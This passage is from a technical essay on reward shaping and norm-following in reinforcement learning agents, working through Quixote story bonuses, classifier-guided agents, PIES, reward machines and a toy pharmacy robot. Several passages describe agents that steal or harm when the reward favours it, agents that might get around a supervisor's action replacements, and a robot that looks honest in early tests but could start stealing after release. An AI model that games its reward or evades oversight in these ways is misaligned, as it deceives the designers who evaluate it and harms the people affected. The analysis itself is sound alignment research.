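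Whether an agent makes this adjustment depends on how it learns. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyze agents whose chosen actions are sometimes replaced by others. Some common learning algorithms ignore the replacements. Others try, to varying degrees, to avoid replacements that reduce their reward, which they could do by planning an honest route or by finding a way around the supervisor.

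### Three kinds of conflict

Al Nahian and colleagues built three small text worlds, each with a different relation between the task and good behavior.

There is no conflict in Playground World. The agent is on a sports team and has to collect and put on gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help its teammates, interrupt them or make fun of them, but the task requires none of these actions.

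In Superhero World, the agent must find out about a bank robbery and stop it. The right way is to do an informant a favor and persuade the robbers to surrender, but beating the informant and shooting the robbers is quicker.

In Clerk World, the agent works in a small post office, where it earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for finishing the job. Whenever it helps or talks to a customer or coworker, it loses the reward for one form chosen at random. None of its options is obviously wrong, so the environment tests only how much reward the agent will give up to be helpful.

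The wording of an action's description can affect how the classifier judges it. To avoid biasing the result with their own wording, Al Nahian and colleagues asked 50 crowd workers to describe the actions and kept three descriptions of each. At every step, the program picked one of the three at random.

### Four agents, and no sum among them

The baseline agent learned from the task reward only. It used an actor-critic method, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. Three more agents used the classifier, which gives each description a score L₊ for acceptable and a score L₋ for unacceptable:

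- GG-pos learned from task reward × L₊
- GG-mix learned from task reward × (L₊ − L₋)
- GG-shaped learned from the unchanged task reward, but multiplied the actor's score for each action by (L₊ − L₋) before choosing

The first two formulas multiply the task reward by the verdict, although Al Nahian and colleagues also write about summing rewards. The difference matters. An action that earns no task reward still earns nothing after multiplication, however good or bad it is. In the invented pharmacy task, the only task reward comes from arriving home, so the verdict on stealing would be multiplied by zero. The verdict on walking home would be the same for a thief and a customer, and theft would remain optimal. (Multiplication does have the merit that an agent can't make a living from polite remarks.)

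GG-shaped's formula can also favor the bad action when the actor's scores are negative, because it multiplies them by L₊ − L₋. An actor's scores can be negative, and only the differences between them determine its choices. Suppose it gives two actions a score of 1 each, so it is equally likely to choose either. If L₊ − L₋ is 2 for the good action and −2 for the bad one, the new scores are 2 and −2, and the agent chooses the good action 98 percent of the time. If both original scores are −1, the agent is still equally likely to choose either action before the adjustment, but the new scores are −2 and 2, and it chooses the bad action 98 percent of the time. Training might keep the scores positive, but the formula doesn't require it. Adding L₊ − L₋ to the actor's scores instead of multiplying would avoid the problem.

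### What the agents did

Al Nahian and colleagues trained each agent five times in each world, for 4,000 episodes in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World.

| World | Task reward | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | all four agents reach the maximum | about 40% "normative" actions for GG-pos and GG-shaped; the baseline learns to do without them |
| Superhero | all four agents reach the maximum | GG-pos and GG-mix almost always take the peaceful route; GG-shaped takes it more often than not; the baseline prefers violence |
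| Clerk | highest for the baseline; about 40% of the highest observed score for GG-shaped | only GG-shaped helps people often |

The 40 percent in Playground World means less than it seems to, because Al Nahian and colleagues count as normative there any action that the task doesn't need, unless it makes the task fail. Taken literally, this includes making fun of teammates. It is also unclear why GG-pos took so many of these actions, since they earn no task reward for it to multiply.

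In Clerk World, by contrast, the formula predicts what happened. GG-pos and GG-mix rarely helped anyone, and Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. If helping earned no task reward of its own, the normative reward was zero.

In Clerk World, the share of GG-shaped's actions that were normative was two to six times that of the other agents. It gave up most of the task reward in doing so, though Al Nahian and colleagues note that a decline in task reward later in training did not come from an increase in normative actions. Some of the loss may instead have come from the agent repeatedly acting against its own plan.

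Al Nahian and colleagues describe the policies in their abstract as "perceived as being more normative", but no one judged the behavior of the finished agents. The crowd workers only wrote descriptions of actions, and the counts use labels that the researchers themselves assigned.

The classifier's own verdicts are another reason for caution. These are its average scores over the three descriptions of some of the actions:

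| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| ask the informant | 0.333 | 0.294 |
| beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| prompt the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Going by the difference between the two columns, walking south scores worse than beating an informant, and shooting the robbers scores slightly better than getting them to surrender. Some workers had used loaded words to describe neutral actions such as going, waiting and looking. The behavior of GG-mix in Superhero World depended on who had described the actions. When Al Nahian and colleagues trained it on one set of descriptions at a time, it strongly preferred the peaceful route with two of the sets and mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third.

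### Whether sums are hard to tune

Al Nahian and colleagues argue that a sum of rewards is hard to tune, because the agent may favor one reward over the other or compromise and end up neither well behaved nor able to do the job. They write that policy shaping balances the two rewards better than summing does. Their experiments can't show this, since none of the four agents learned from a sum. They also tried including the classifier's output in the network's training loss, but those agents generally struggled to converge.

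The claim is still plausible. In Pharmacy World, the bonus needed to prevent theft depended on the map, and there is likewise no natural way to convert a classifier's score into a number of stamped forms. Multiplication avoids part of this problem, because doubling every task reward doubles the value of every route and leaves their ranking unchanged.

But policy shaping needs tuning too. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest scaling the classifier's output to make GG-shaped more or less normative. In their formula, scaling multiplies the final scores of all actions by the same number, so the ranking stays the same and the agent only becomes more or less random in following it. A designer would need a different formula to set the balance between the task and the norms.

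A designer also doesn't have to find the balance by trial and error. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, present methods for building a learning environment that ensures the agent learns behavior aligned with several moral values while it pursues its own objective. That guarantee is only as good as the formal statement of those values, and a classifier that labels walking south as bad behavior would be a poor source for that statement.

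### Re-ranking after training

A later experiment comes closer to the robot that kept asking the time. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents on task reward alone and re-ranked their actions only afterwards. They used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures with labels for harmful acts. The final probability of each action was

(1 − α) × the agent's probability + α × the classifier's probability

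where α sets the weight of the classifier. Sampling from this mixture with α = 0.5 is the same as flipping a coin at every step to decide whether the agent or the classifier chooses.

| Agent | Points, as a percentage of those available | Ethical violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Task reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Penalty for harmful actions during training | 27.7 | 106 |
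| Re-ranked after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

With α = 0.5, re-ranking removed the additional violations but also most of the points the agent had gained by learning. The agent in the third row was trained with a penalty subtracted from its values for harmful actions. It kept 93 percent of the points and committed almost as few violations as the re-ranked agent. One would expect this if an agent can plan around a restriction imposed during training but not one added later.

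The comparison isn't quite even, because each re-ranked agent was steered away from only one kind of violation, and the table averages the results of these agents. On the kinds they targeted, they often did better than the agent with the penalty, scoring 79 against 98 for deception and 85 against 113 for physical harm. Mujtaba and colleagues also value being able to change the steering without retraining, though it can also make an agent more harmful. When they steered the agent with the penalty towards harm, its levels of deception and killing rose close to those of the agent trained on task reward alone.

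*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) reports that a language model with some knowledge of ethics steered agents towards moral behavior in 25 text adventures without reducing their performance. That result was impossible in Clerk World by design, because each helpful act cancels the reward for a form. How much task reward an agent loses therefore depends on both the method and how often the task conflicts with the norms.

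### Rewards learned from ordinary behavior

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, change the reward, and learn the change from people's behavior instead of their writing. They doubt that stories are detailed enough for tasks like driving. Their method assumes that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to achieve, so an agent can learn from records of people walking or shopping even if its own goals are quite different.

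The method compares the agent's probability for each action with the human probability. The agent gets a penalty if it is more likely than people to do something they almost never do, and a bonus if it is less likely than people to do something they nearly always do. The size of the penalty or bonus depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

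In the first of three tests, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk, losing a point per step. Sixteen babies are in the way. The robot comforts the five who are crying by moving onto their squares, but hurts the others if it moves onto theirs. With the added rewards, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more. It even comforted more than the simulated humans in the data, which were random walkers that followed the rules about babies 95 percent of the time. The experiment shows that an agent can recover rules from clean data, but it does not show whether real human behavior contains them so clearly.

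The milk task has 48,620 shortest routes, all of which earn the same task reward. As with breakfast in *9:05*, a bonus can pick a kinder route from these without reducing the task reward. In the second test, a driving agent hit fewer injured cats with no significant change in task reward or collisions. In the third, the agent had to change lanes to pick up elderly people stranded in traffic, and its task reward was slightly lower.

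Wu and Lin's method doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The bonus is not a difference of potentials, and it isn't a fixed reward either, since it changes as the agent learns. Suppose people choose a helpful action 95 percent of the time and divide the rest equally among three others. This calculation, too, doesn't come from a paper. For an agent that chooses among the four at random, the divergence is 1.70. Once the agent helps 90 percent of the time and divides the rest equally, the divergence is 0.02, so the bonus has almost disappeared. If helping reduces the task reward, the agent then has a reason to help less often, until the divergence is large enough for the bonus to make up for the lost reward again. Otherwise, it has no reason to stop helping.

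## Story advice that cannot change the optimal policy

Quixote lets the agent keep its story bonuses, and this is why they can make the honest trip the best one. A designer could also make the agent give them back. In the toy errand, where stealing takes 6 steps and buying takes 12, suppose the robot still earns 5 for each of the three story events but loses the whole sum on the step that takes it home. (Like the earlier calculations about this robot, those below do not come from any paper.)

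| Route | Task reward | Bonuses earned | Total if it keeps them | Total if it repays them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal at once | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Go to the bank, hand over the prescription, then steal | 8 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Buy | 8 | 15 | 23 | 8 |

Buying is back at 8 and stealing is still at 14, so the robot steals. A larger bonus makes no difference. At 50 per event, the robot collects 150 and returns 150. Even a robot already at the counter with its money has no reason to pay, because it must return 10 whatever it does next and would also have to return the 5 it gets for paying. Paying and stealing are tied at that point, and one step of queueing makes stealing better.

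The rebuilt bonus meets the conditions of Ng and colleagues' theorem but no longer does what Riedl and Harrison wanted. It may still help the agent learn, though how much depends on how the designer rebuilds it.

### When to take the bonus back

With discounting, the agent has to repay more than it received, because a later deduction counts for less. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, give the exact amount. They wrote the rule for intrinsic motivation, which usually means bonuses for exploring. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as usual until the last of its N steps, when it receives

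−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

instead of a bonus. If γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 3 on the first of six steps, it repays 5.08 on the sixth, which is worth exactly 3 at the start. The proof requires only that a bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. Story bonuses meet this condition, since they depend on the events so far.

Under this rule, an untrained agent earns small rewards along the way and then takes a large loss at the end, so it may wrongly learn to avoid finishing. The pharmacy robot, for example, would take the loss when it arrived home. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting the average bonus from every step, which brings the expected final loss to about zero.

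They tested both versions in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The task reward is 1 at the goal. The bonus for being in a position shrinks with each visit, but it can still pay the agent to dawdle. In Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the same group added versions that take back each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps:

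F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋ᴅ / γᴰ

Anything still outstanding falls due on the last step. These are the results for the setting in which the bonus most often changed the optimal policy, with γ = 0.995:

| Bonus | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average steps per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | never | 634.8 |
| kept | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| repaid at the end | never | 634.7 |
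| repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Agents that kept the bonus took well over 50% longer to reach the goal than those that repaid it after 1 or 10 steps. The second row is the plain kind of bonus that Quixote uses, so the experiment shows that repayment can improve both the final policy and the speed of learning. But this benefit requires a task where the bonus is a distraction. In a test with γ = 0.99 and a smaller bonus, the agent that received no bonus learned the task and ended with slightly shorter trips than the agent that kept the bonus.

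If the repayment delay D is short, the agent soon discovers that the bonus is worthless and stops following it. A longer delay makes the hint last longer but also prolongs the mistaken belief that the bonus is worth having. Forbes and colleagues also allow a designer to spread the repayment over several steps, as long as the agent repays each bonus exactly once and never in advance. They prove that this general rule covers every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policy.

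### A first guess that experience corrects

How can a reward that always cancels out teach an agent anything? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that it does the same job as a choice of starting estimates. A Q-learning agent, like the one in Pharmacy World, corrects its estimates by this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + F(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

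Here α is the learning rate, r is the task reward and F is the shaping reward. Wiewiora compares this agent with another that receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s.

Suppose withdrawing money raises the robot's potential from 0 to 5, each step costs 1, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The first robot starts with all its estimates at 0. When it withdraws the money, the bracket is −1 + 5 + 0 − 0 = 4, so its estimate for withdrawing rises by 2. The second robot gets no shaping reward, but its estimates for actions it can take once it has the money start at 5. Its bracket is −1 + 0 + 5 − 0 = 4, so its estimate for withdrawing also rises by 2. Wiewiora proves by induction that the two agents always make the same corrections if they have the same experiences. They also choose each action with the same probability under all the usual selection methods, because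 these depend only on the differences between estimates in a state.

A story used as a potential gives the robot an initial estimate of how valuable each state is. The robot starts by assigning a higher value to states in which it has already been to the bank, and it revises this estimate as it learns from experience. The initial estimate is the same for every action in a state, so a robot at its front door has no initial preference for going to the bank. It develops one only after trying a step that leads further into the story.

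*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because both agents need the same sequence of samples. The objection seems too strong for agents that store their estimates in a table, since the two agents choose actions with the same probabilities and their experiences differ only by chance. The objection is stronger when a neural network produces the estimates, because a designer can't easily set the starting value for each state.

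Wiewiora warns that a bad guess can be costly. If the starting estimates are too low, an agent may need a time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions before it first finds the goal. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko show that even a potential that always points the right way can fail for this reason. They add a constant to it everywhere except in end states:

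Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b / (γ − 1)

This raises the shaping reward by b on every step except the last. The paper derives b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r as the best choice, where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the reward for an ordinary step.

The test used a grid where the only reward was 1 at the goal and γ was 0.95. For starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, the formula gives shifts of −0.05, 0 and 0.05. In each case, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps, even though none of the shifts changed which squares had higher potential.

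When every step instead gave a reward of -1, as in the pharmacy errand, the matching shift again did best but was unreliable. With a starting estimate of 0, the shift lowers the potential of every state except end states by 20. Any ending, including a time limit, then brings a shaping reward of around 20, and some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

Late in a long story, shaping rewards may also discourage an untrained agent from trying the events it should try. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the events so far have raised the potential to 27. An event that raises it by 3 more brings a shaping reward of 0.9 × 30 − 27 = 0, and a less important event brings a negative one. To avoid this, Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially.

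### Turning any bonus into a potential

Quixote's trajectory tree supplies a potential, but other advice may not. For example, the classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant* scores single actions, and nobody has worked out a potential from it, which would need a number for each state. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tried to have the agent learn the potential while it learns the task.

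Let B(s, a) be the bonus the designer has in mind. The agent keeps a second table Φ(s, a) and corrects it after each step:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β × [−B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

where β is another learning rate. Because of the minus sign before B, the table comes to hold the negative of all the bonuses still to come. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), with the new table used for the first term and the old one for the second. Once the table is accurate, this reward equals B on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the optimal policy would stay the same as long as the table started at zero.

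In one test, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps. The bonus rewarded pushing the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. With the discount factor γ tuned for each method, agents with the learned potential averaged 9,982 steps over 50 runs at the end of training. Agents with the plain bonus averaged 9,511 steps, and those with no bonus averaged 5,115. With γ fixed at 0.8, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115, respectively.

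But there is a contradiction in the method. If a plain bonus changes the optimal policy, a reward that equals it on average should change the policy too. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. (Harutyunyan is one of the authors.) The shaped value of an action differs from its task value by the current entry in the table:

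Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

The 2015 proof uses the starting entry, Φ₀, which is correct only for the agent's first action. The current entry can differ between actions in the same state, so it can change how those actions rank.

This problem changes the pharmacy robot's choice from stealing to buying. Once the table is accurate, its entry at the front door is −15 for setting out to buy and 0 for setting out to steal. The shaped values are then 8 + 15 = 23 for buying and 14 for stealing, the same as with Quixote's plain bonus. A designer who wanted honesty would be pleased, but the method was supposed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

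Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the error in a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding Φₜ back before choosing an action fixed this, but the corrected agents learned more slowly with good advice than agents without advice.

### Advice that fades out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ separately, then chooses the action with the highest value of

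Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. PIES is a form of policy shaping, but unlike the agents that re-rank actions with the *Goofus and Gallant* classifier, a PIES agent ends up following the optimal policy for the task.

In the two-by-two grid, PIES agents found the shortest route even with the bad advice. With good advice, they learned faster than agents without advice, both there and in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. But Behboudian and colleagues set C to suit the advice. They tried values from 5 to 50 in the small grid, and 5 worked best for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice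 and drop good advice too early.

Removing the advice entirely can also lower an agent's performance. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes and colleagues tested PIES and their own earlier methods in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that agents depend on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. PIES agents did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus's weight approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

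The methods that later subtract the bonus did no better. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 a bonus from the first step grows by a factor of around 10¹⁹ before it is subtracted on the last. Agents facing such large deductions learned to stand still and never scored a point. (On a 12-step errand with the same γ, the deduction is at most 12 percent larger than the bonus.) Subtracting the bonus after one step avoided this growth, but those agents still scored less than agents that kept the bonus.

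Forbes and colleagues' new method, ADOPS, takes back only as much as it must. It compares each action with the agent's current policy, first by task reward alone and then with bonuses included. Let Ω be the amount by which the action falls short of the policy when bonuses count. The method then adds a correction to the bonus:

- If the action is worse than the policy by task reward, the correction is the smaller of 0 and Ω − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number.
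- If the action is at least as good by task reward, the correction is the larger of 0 and Ω.

Suppose each route to the medicine is a single action and the robot's current policy is to steal. Buying has a task reward of 8 and stealing has 14, but a bonus of 15 raises buying to 23, while stealing gets no bonus. Because Ω is −9, the correction removes slightly more than 9 from the bonus for buying, leaving just under 6. The total for buying is then just under 14, so the robot still steals. If buying had the higher task reward, the robot could have kept the full bonus of 15.

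A version that phased in the correction during training scored significantly higher than the plain bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge* (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). The guarantee assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. In a game this hard, whether the agent gets close to the optimal policy matters more than whether that policy is preserved.

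### Stories as reward machines

Research on reward machines comes closest to a trajectory tree with safe bonuses. A reward machine is a small state diagram that records which events have happened so far and gives a reward for each transition. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) uses the example of reaching places a, b and c in that order. The agent learns from the state of the world together with the state of the machine, much as Quixote's agent learns from an extended state.

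*Reward Machines* (2020) describes how to derive a potential from the machine. A program calculates how much reward an agent could still earn from each of the machine's states, ignoring the details of the world, and turns these values into potentials. The shaping reward then encourages progress through the sequence without changing the optimal policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2008 method by Grześ and Kudenko that sets the potential by the agent's current position in a plan. A trajectory tree could serve the same purpose, using many stories instead of one plan.

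Quixote lacks the half of a reward machine that defines the task. Suppose such a machine gives the toy robot 20 for arriving home with medicine only if the robot has paid for it. Stealing is then worth −6, and buying is still worth 8. The designer can add story bonuses and take them all back when the robot gets home, and the robot will still buy. The order of events is now part of the task, so the potential only needs to help the robot complete it.

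Unreliable event detection, the problem in Robbery World, also affects reward machines. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) weight the potential of each machine state by how strongly the agent believes it is in that state. If paying raises the potential by 5 and the agent is 70 percent sure it has paid, the potential rises by 3.5.

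With a potential of this kind, mistaking one event for another can misdirect the agent during training but can't change which policy is optimal, as long as the potential is zero at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the designer keeps revising the potential. A mistake in the reward that the machine gives for completing the task can still change the optimal policy. Safe bonuses also wouldn't have fixed the problem in Robbery World. The agent would have later lost all the bonus reward it gained for acting out the robbery, and its best policy would again have been to have John arrested immediately.

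### When the task reward already forbids theft

This use of stories suits a task reward that already includes the norms but is hard to learn from. Suppose the toy robot loses 10 for stealing. Theft is then worth 4 and buying 8, so the robot should buy, but it may take a long time to learn this. If it chooses at random among four actions and only one sequence completes each trip, it will steal the medicine on one attempt in 4,096 and buy it on one in about 17 million. It could easily learn to steal before it has completed a single purchase. If the bank is four steps away, the robot will withdraw money on one attempt in 256, and a bonus based on the story can reward that as progress.

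Repayment also removes a side effect of Quixote's bonus. The robot stops asking the pharmacist for advice it doesn't need, because asking takes 4 steps and it can't keep the bonus. But the story can no longer make up for a penalty that is too small, so this robot steals once the queue is longer than 4 steps, regardless of the stories.

The guarantee applies to an agent that has finished learning, but a designer may test or release one earlier. Suppose a PIES robot has the original task reward, no penalty for theft, and estimates that are already accurate. Buying scores 8 + 15ξ and stealing scores 14, so the robot buys while ξ is above 0.4. With C = 100, it starts stealing in episode 62. A designer who tested it in episode 50 would see it buy and might credit the stories with teaching it honesty.

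Bonuses that are subtracted at the end can produce the same illusion. In basic Q-learning, the effect of a reward moves back about one step per trip. If the robot keeps taking the honest route, the bonus for withdrawing money on the fourth step reaches its estimate at the front door on the fourth trip, but the subtraction reaches it only on the twelfth. Forbes and colleagues count this delay as an advantage because the agent keeps following the hints for a while. That is true if the task reward favors buying, but if it favors theft, the robot behaves well only until it learns the task properly, and it could start stealing after its release if it is still learning.

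## When a changed policy expresses a value and when it distorts the task

A robot that starts to steal once it has learned its task properly is doing what its task reward favors. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer meant the reward to cover. The robot in the toy example earns 20 for bringing medicine home and loses 1 per step. A designer could have meant three different things by this reward.

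If the reward fully states what the designer wants, stealing is the right answer, and a bonus that makes the robot buy distorts the task. Hardly anyone would interpret the pharmacy errand this way, but the interpretation is natural for a warehouse robot whose reward already includes everything its owner cares about. For that robot, any change that makes a worse route optimal is an error, and the designer should use potential-based shaping or subtract the bonuses from later rewards.

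The reward could also be incomplete, because the designer cares whether the robot pays but left payment out. Preserving the optimal policy would then preserve the omission, so the policy has to change. It also has to change in the right way, since a bonus can reward things the designer never cared about.

Or the reward could describe a goal that the robot should pursue only within limits, so that no number of saved steps justifies theft. A finite bonus can't enforce such a limit, because theft becomes the better choice once it saves enough steps. With a bonus of 5 per story event, this happens when the queue takes more than 9 steps at the bank, or more than 5 at the counter. Riedl's remark that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal" is accurate in this respect, since a large enough saving can outweigh a preference.

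Riedl drew a related distinction at a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Session 8*. Strong value alignment would keep robots from ever harming humans, intentionally or not, which Riedl thought nearly impossible. Weak value alignment, which seemed more reasonable to Riedl, gives systems people's values and has them act accordingly. A story bonus is a form of weak alignment, under which an agent could still steal in extreme circumstances.

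### A test for intended change

To tell an intended change from a distortion, a designer can write the intended objective as the task reward plus the norm, in numbers that do not come from the story bonus. Every policy that is optimal under the task reward plus the bonus should also be optimal under this objective. The designer then changes the costs and the map and checks again. (Neither this test nor the calculations about the toy errand in this section come from a paper.)

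A bonus can rule out some of the policies that are optimal under the intended objective without distorting the task, as long as it makes no other policies optimal. For example, a story can favor one of several equally good ways to spend the morning.

Suppose the designer considers theft as bad as 30 extra steps. The intended objective is then the task reward minus 30 for stealing, so theft scores −16 and buying scores 8. The robot instead learns from the task reward plus 5 for each of the three story events.

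| Change to the errand | Best under the intended objective | Best with the story bonus | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | buy | buy | yes |
| all distances doubled | buy | buy | yes |
| 12-step queue at the bank | buy | steal at once | no |
| 8-step queue to pay | buy | go to the bank, hand over the prescription, then steal | no |
| optional story event: ask for advice, 4 steps | buy without asking | ask, then buy | no |
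| 30-step queue at the bank | steal | steal | yes |

A designer who tested the robot only on the original errand would see it buy the medicine and conclude that the bonus worked. Raising the bonus to 10 per event makes the robot wait at the bank exactly as long as the intended objective requires, but it still leaves the payment queue too early and asks for advice it doesn't need.

If we apply Ng and colleagues' theorem to the intended objective instead of the task reward, it identifies bonuses that preserve that objective's optimal policy in every environment. The story bonus must equal the norm's reward plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero at the end of the episode. The stories can then help the robot learn a norm that somebody has already written down.

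A reward for buying can lead to different behavior than a penalty for stealing, even when both change the difference in value between the two by the same amount. Suppose the robot can buy, steal, or stay at home, which is worth 0. With a penalty of 30 for theft, it buys if the queue is shorter than 8 steps, stays at home if it is longer, and never steals. With a reward of 30 for buying and no penalty for theft, it buys until the queue exceeds 24 steps, and then it steals. A method that rewards story events can only encourage shopping and cannot discourage theft as the penalty does.

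### Limits instead of prices

In the last row of the table, even the intended objective favors theft, because a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty of 30. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives a similar example, ShopWorld. An agent with 50 dollars sees a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to it. It can buy the trinket or steal it, and it loses 100 if caught stealing. With these numbers, buying is worth about 30 and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the probability of being caught. Stealing is therefore optimal whenever that probability is below about 30 percent.

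Arnold and colleagues propose writing norms in formal logic and having the agent maximize its reward only over the actions that best satisfy them. They illustrate this with a three-by-three grid that has two goals. The nearer goal is forbidden and may have the higher reward, but the agent learns to go to the other one.

A ban removes taking unpaid medicine from the toy robot's available actions before it compares routes. Even if a queue of 144 steps reduces the value of buying to −136, the robot doesn't steal. It must learn with the ban in place, or it could end up like the policy-shaped robot that kept asking the time. It also needs a lawful way to stop. The weak drugs provided one in Pharmacy World, and the toy robot could go home empty-handed.

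Whether an action breaks a norm can depend on what happened before it. For example, leaving with medicine is theft only if nobody has paid for it. Arnold and colleagues construct a case in which the correct action in one state alternates between two options, depending on the agent's previous state. An agent that sees only its present state breaks the norm half the time, whatever it does. Quixote's extended state already includes a record of earlier events, so a designer could use the trajectory tree to decide when leaving is allowed instead of rewarding the agent for each event.

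When norms take strict priority over the task reward, the agent first reduces violations as far as possible, then uses the reward to choose among the remaining policies. This helps when every option breaks some norm. Arnold and colleagues mention a house fire during a drought, when opening a hydrant breaks water restrictions. If the rules forbid both using the water and letting the house burn, a ban on all violations leaves no permitted action, but if the norms are ranked, the agent can break the less important one.

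But strict priority handles small risks badly. Some of the planning methods that Arnold and colleagues cite maximize the probability of satisfying the norms and let the agent pursue reward only among the policies that tie for the highest probability. Suppose a card payment has a one-in-a-million chance of failing unnoticed, so that the robot leaves without paying. Staying at home doesn't carry that risk, so the robot never goes out. The designer can set a tolerable level of risk, but must then decide how much risk is acceptable to get a box of medicine.

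A very large penalty for theft often has the same effect as a ban. If no queue in town exceeds 144 steps, a penalty of 200 is enough. The designer has to know how long the longest queue can be, but unlike a large story bonus, a large penalty doesn't lead the robot to go and collect advice.

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, combine hard limits with a softer incentive. People write the safety and legal norms as rules, and if the agent chooses a forbidden action, the program carries out the nearest permitted one. The agent can break social norms, which a model learns from human behavior, but doing so damages its reputation w, a number from 0 to 1. A positive task reward r becomes w × r, and a negative one becomes (2 − w) × r, so an agent in disgrace earns nothing and pays double. Each step that respects the norms raises the reputation to

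w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001

up to a maximum of 1. A smaller α means slower forgiveness. With α = 10, four good steps restore a reputation of zero.

In their first test, an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 100 and loses 1 per step. Leaving the grid is forbidden, and walking on the lawn breaks a social norm. Varys and colleagues compare three routes:

| α | Steps to regain full reputation | Straight across the lawn | Less serious trespass | Around the lawn |
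|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

Going around is the best of the three once α is 1.2 or lower. Varys and colleagues conclude that it is then always optimal in this grid, but their formulas suggest otherwise. An agent can cross the lawn, step back and forth on permitted squares until its reputation is restored, and then enter the goal. With α = 1.2 and their discount factor of 0.99, six extra steps are enough, and this route is worth about 70, which is more than going around is worth. (This calculation is not in the paper.) So the agent can still make up for walking on the lawn by waiting. With a low enough α, waiting would not be worthwhile, but the designer would have to look for such routes to know how low.

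The second test, a simulated road junction, gives better evidence for separating the two kinds of norm. Simulated human drivers took 217 to 225 time steps to get through. An agent with only the safety and traffic rules took about 150 and accelerated aggressively. An agent with only the learned norms took about 160 and drove through the junction when it should have waited. It also exceeded the speed limit, as some of the drivers in its data did. An agent with both kinds of norm and α = 0.1 took 225 steps on average, and its driving did not differ significantly from that of the simulated humans in a statistical test.

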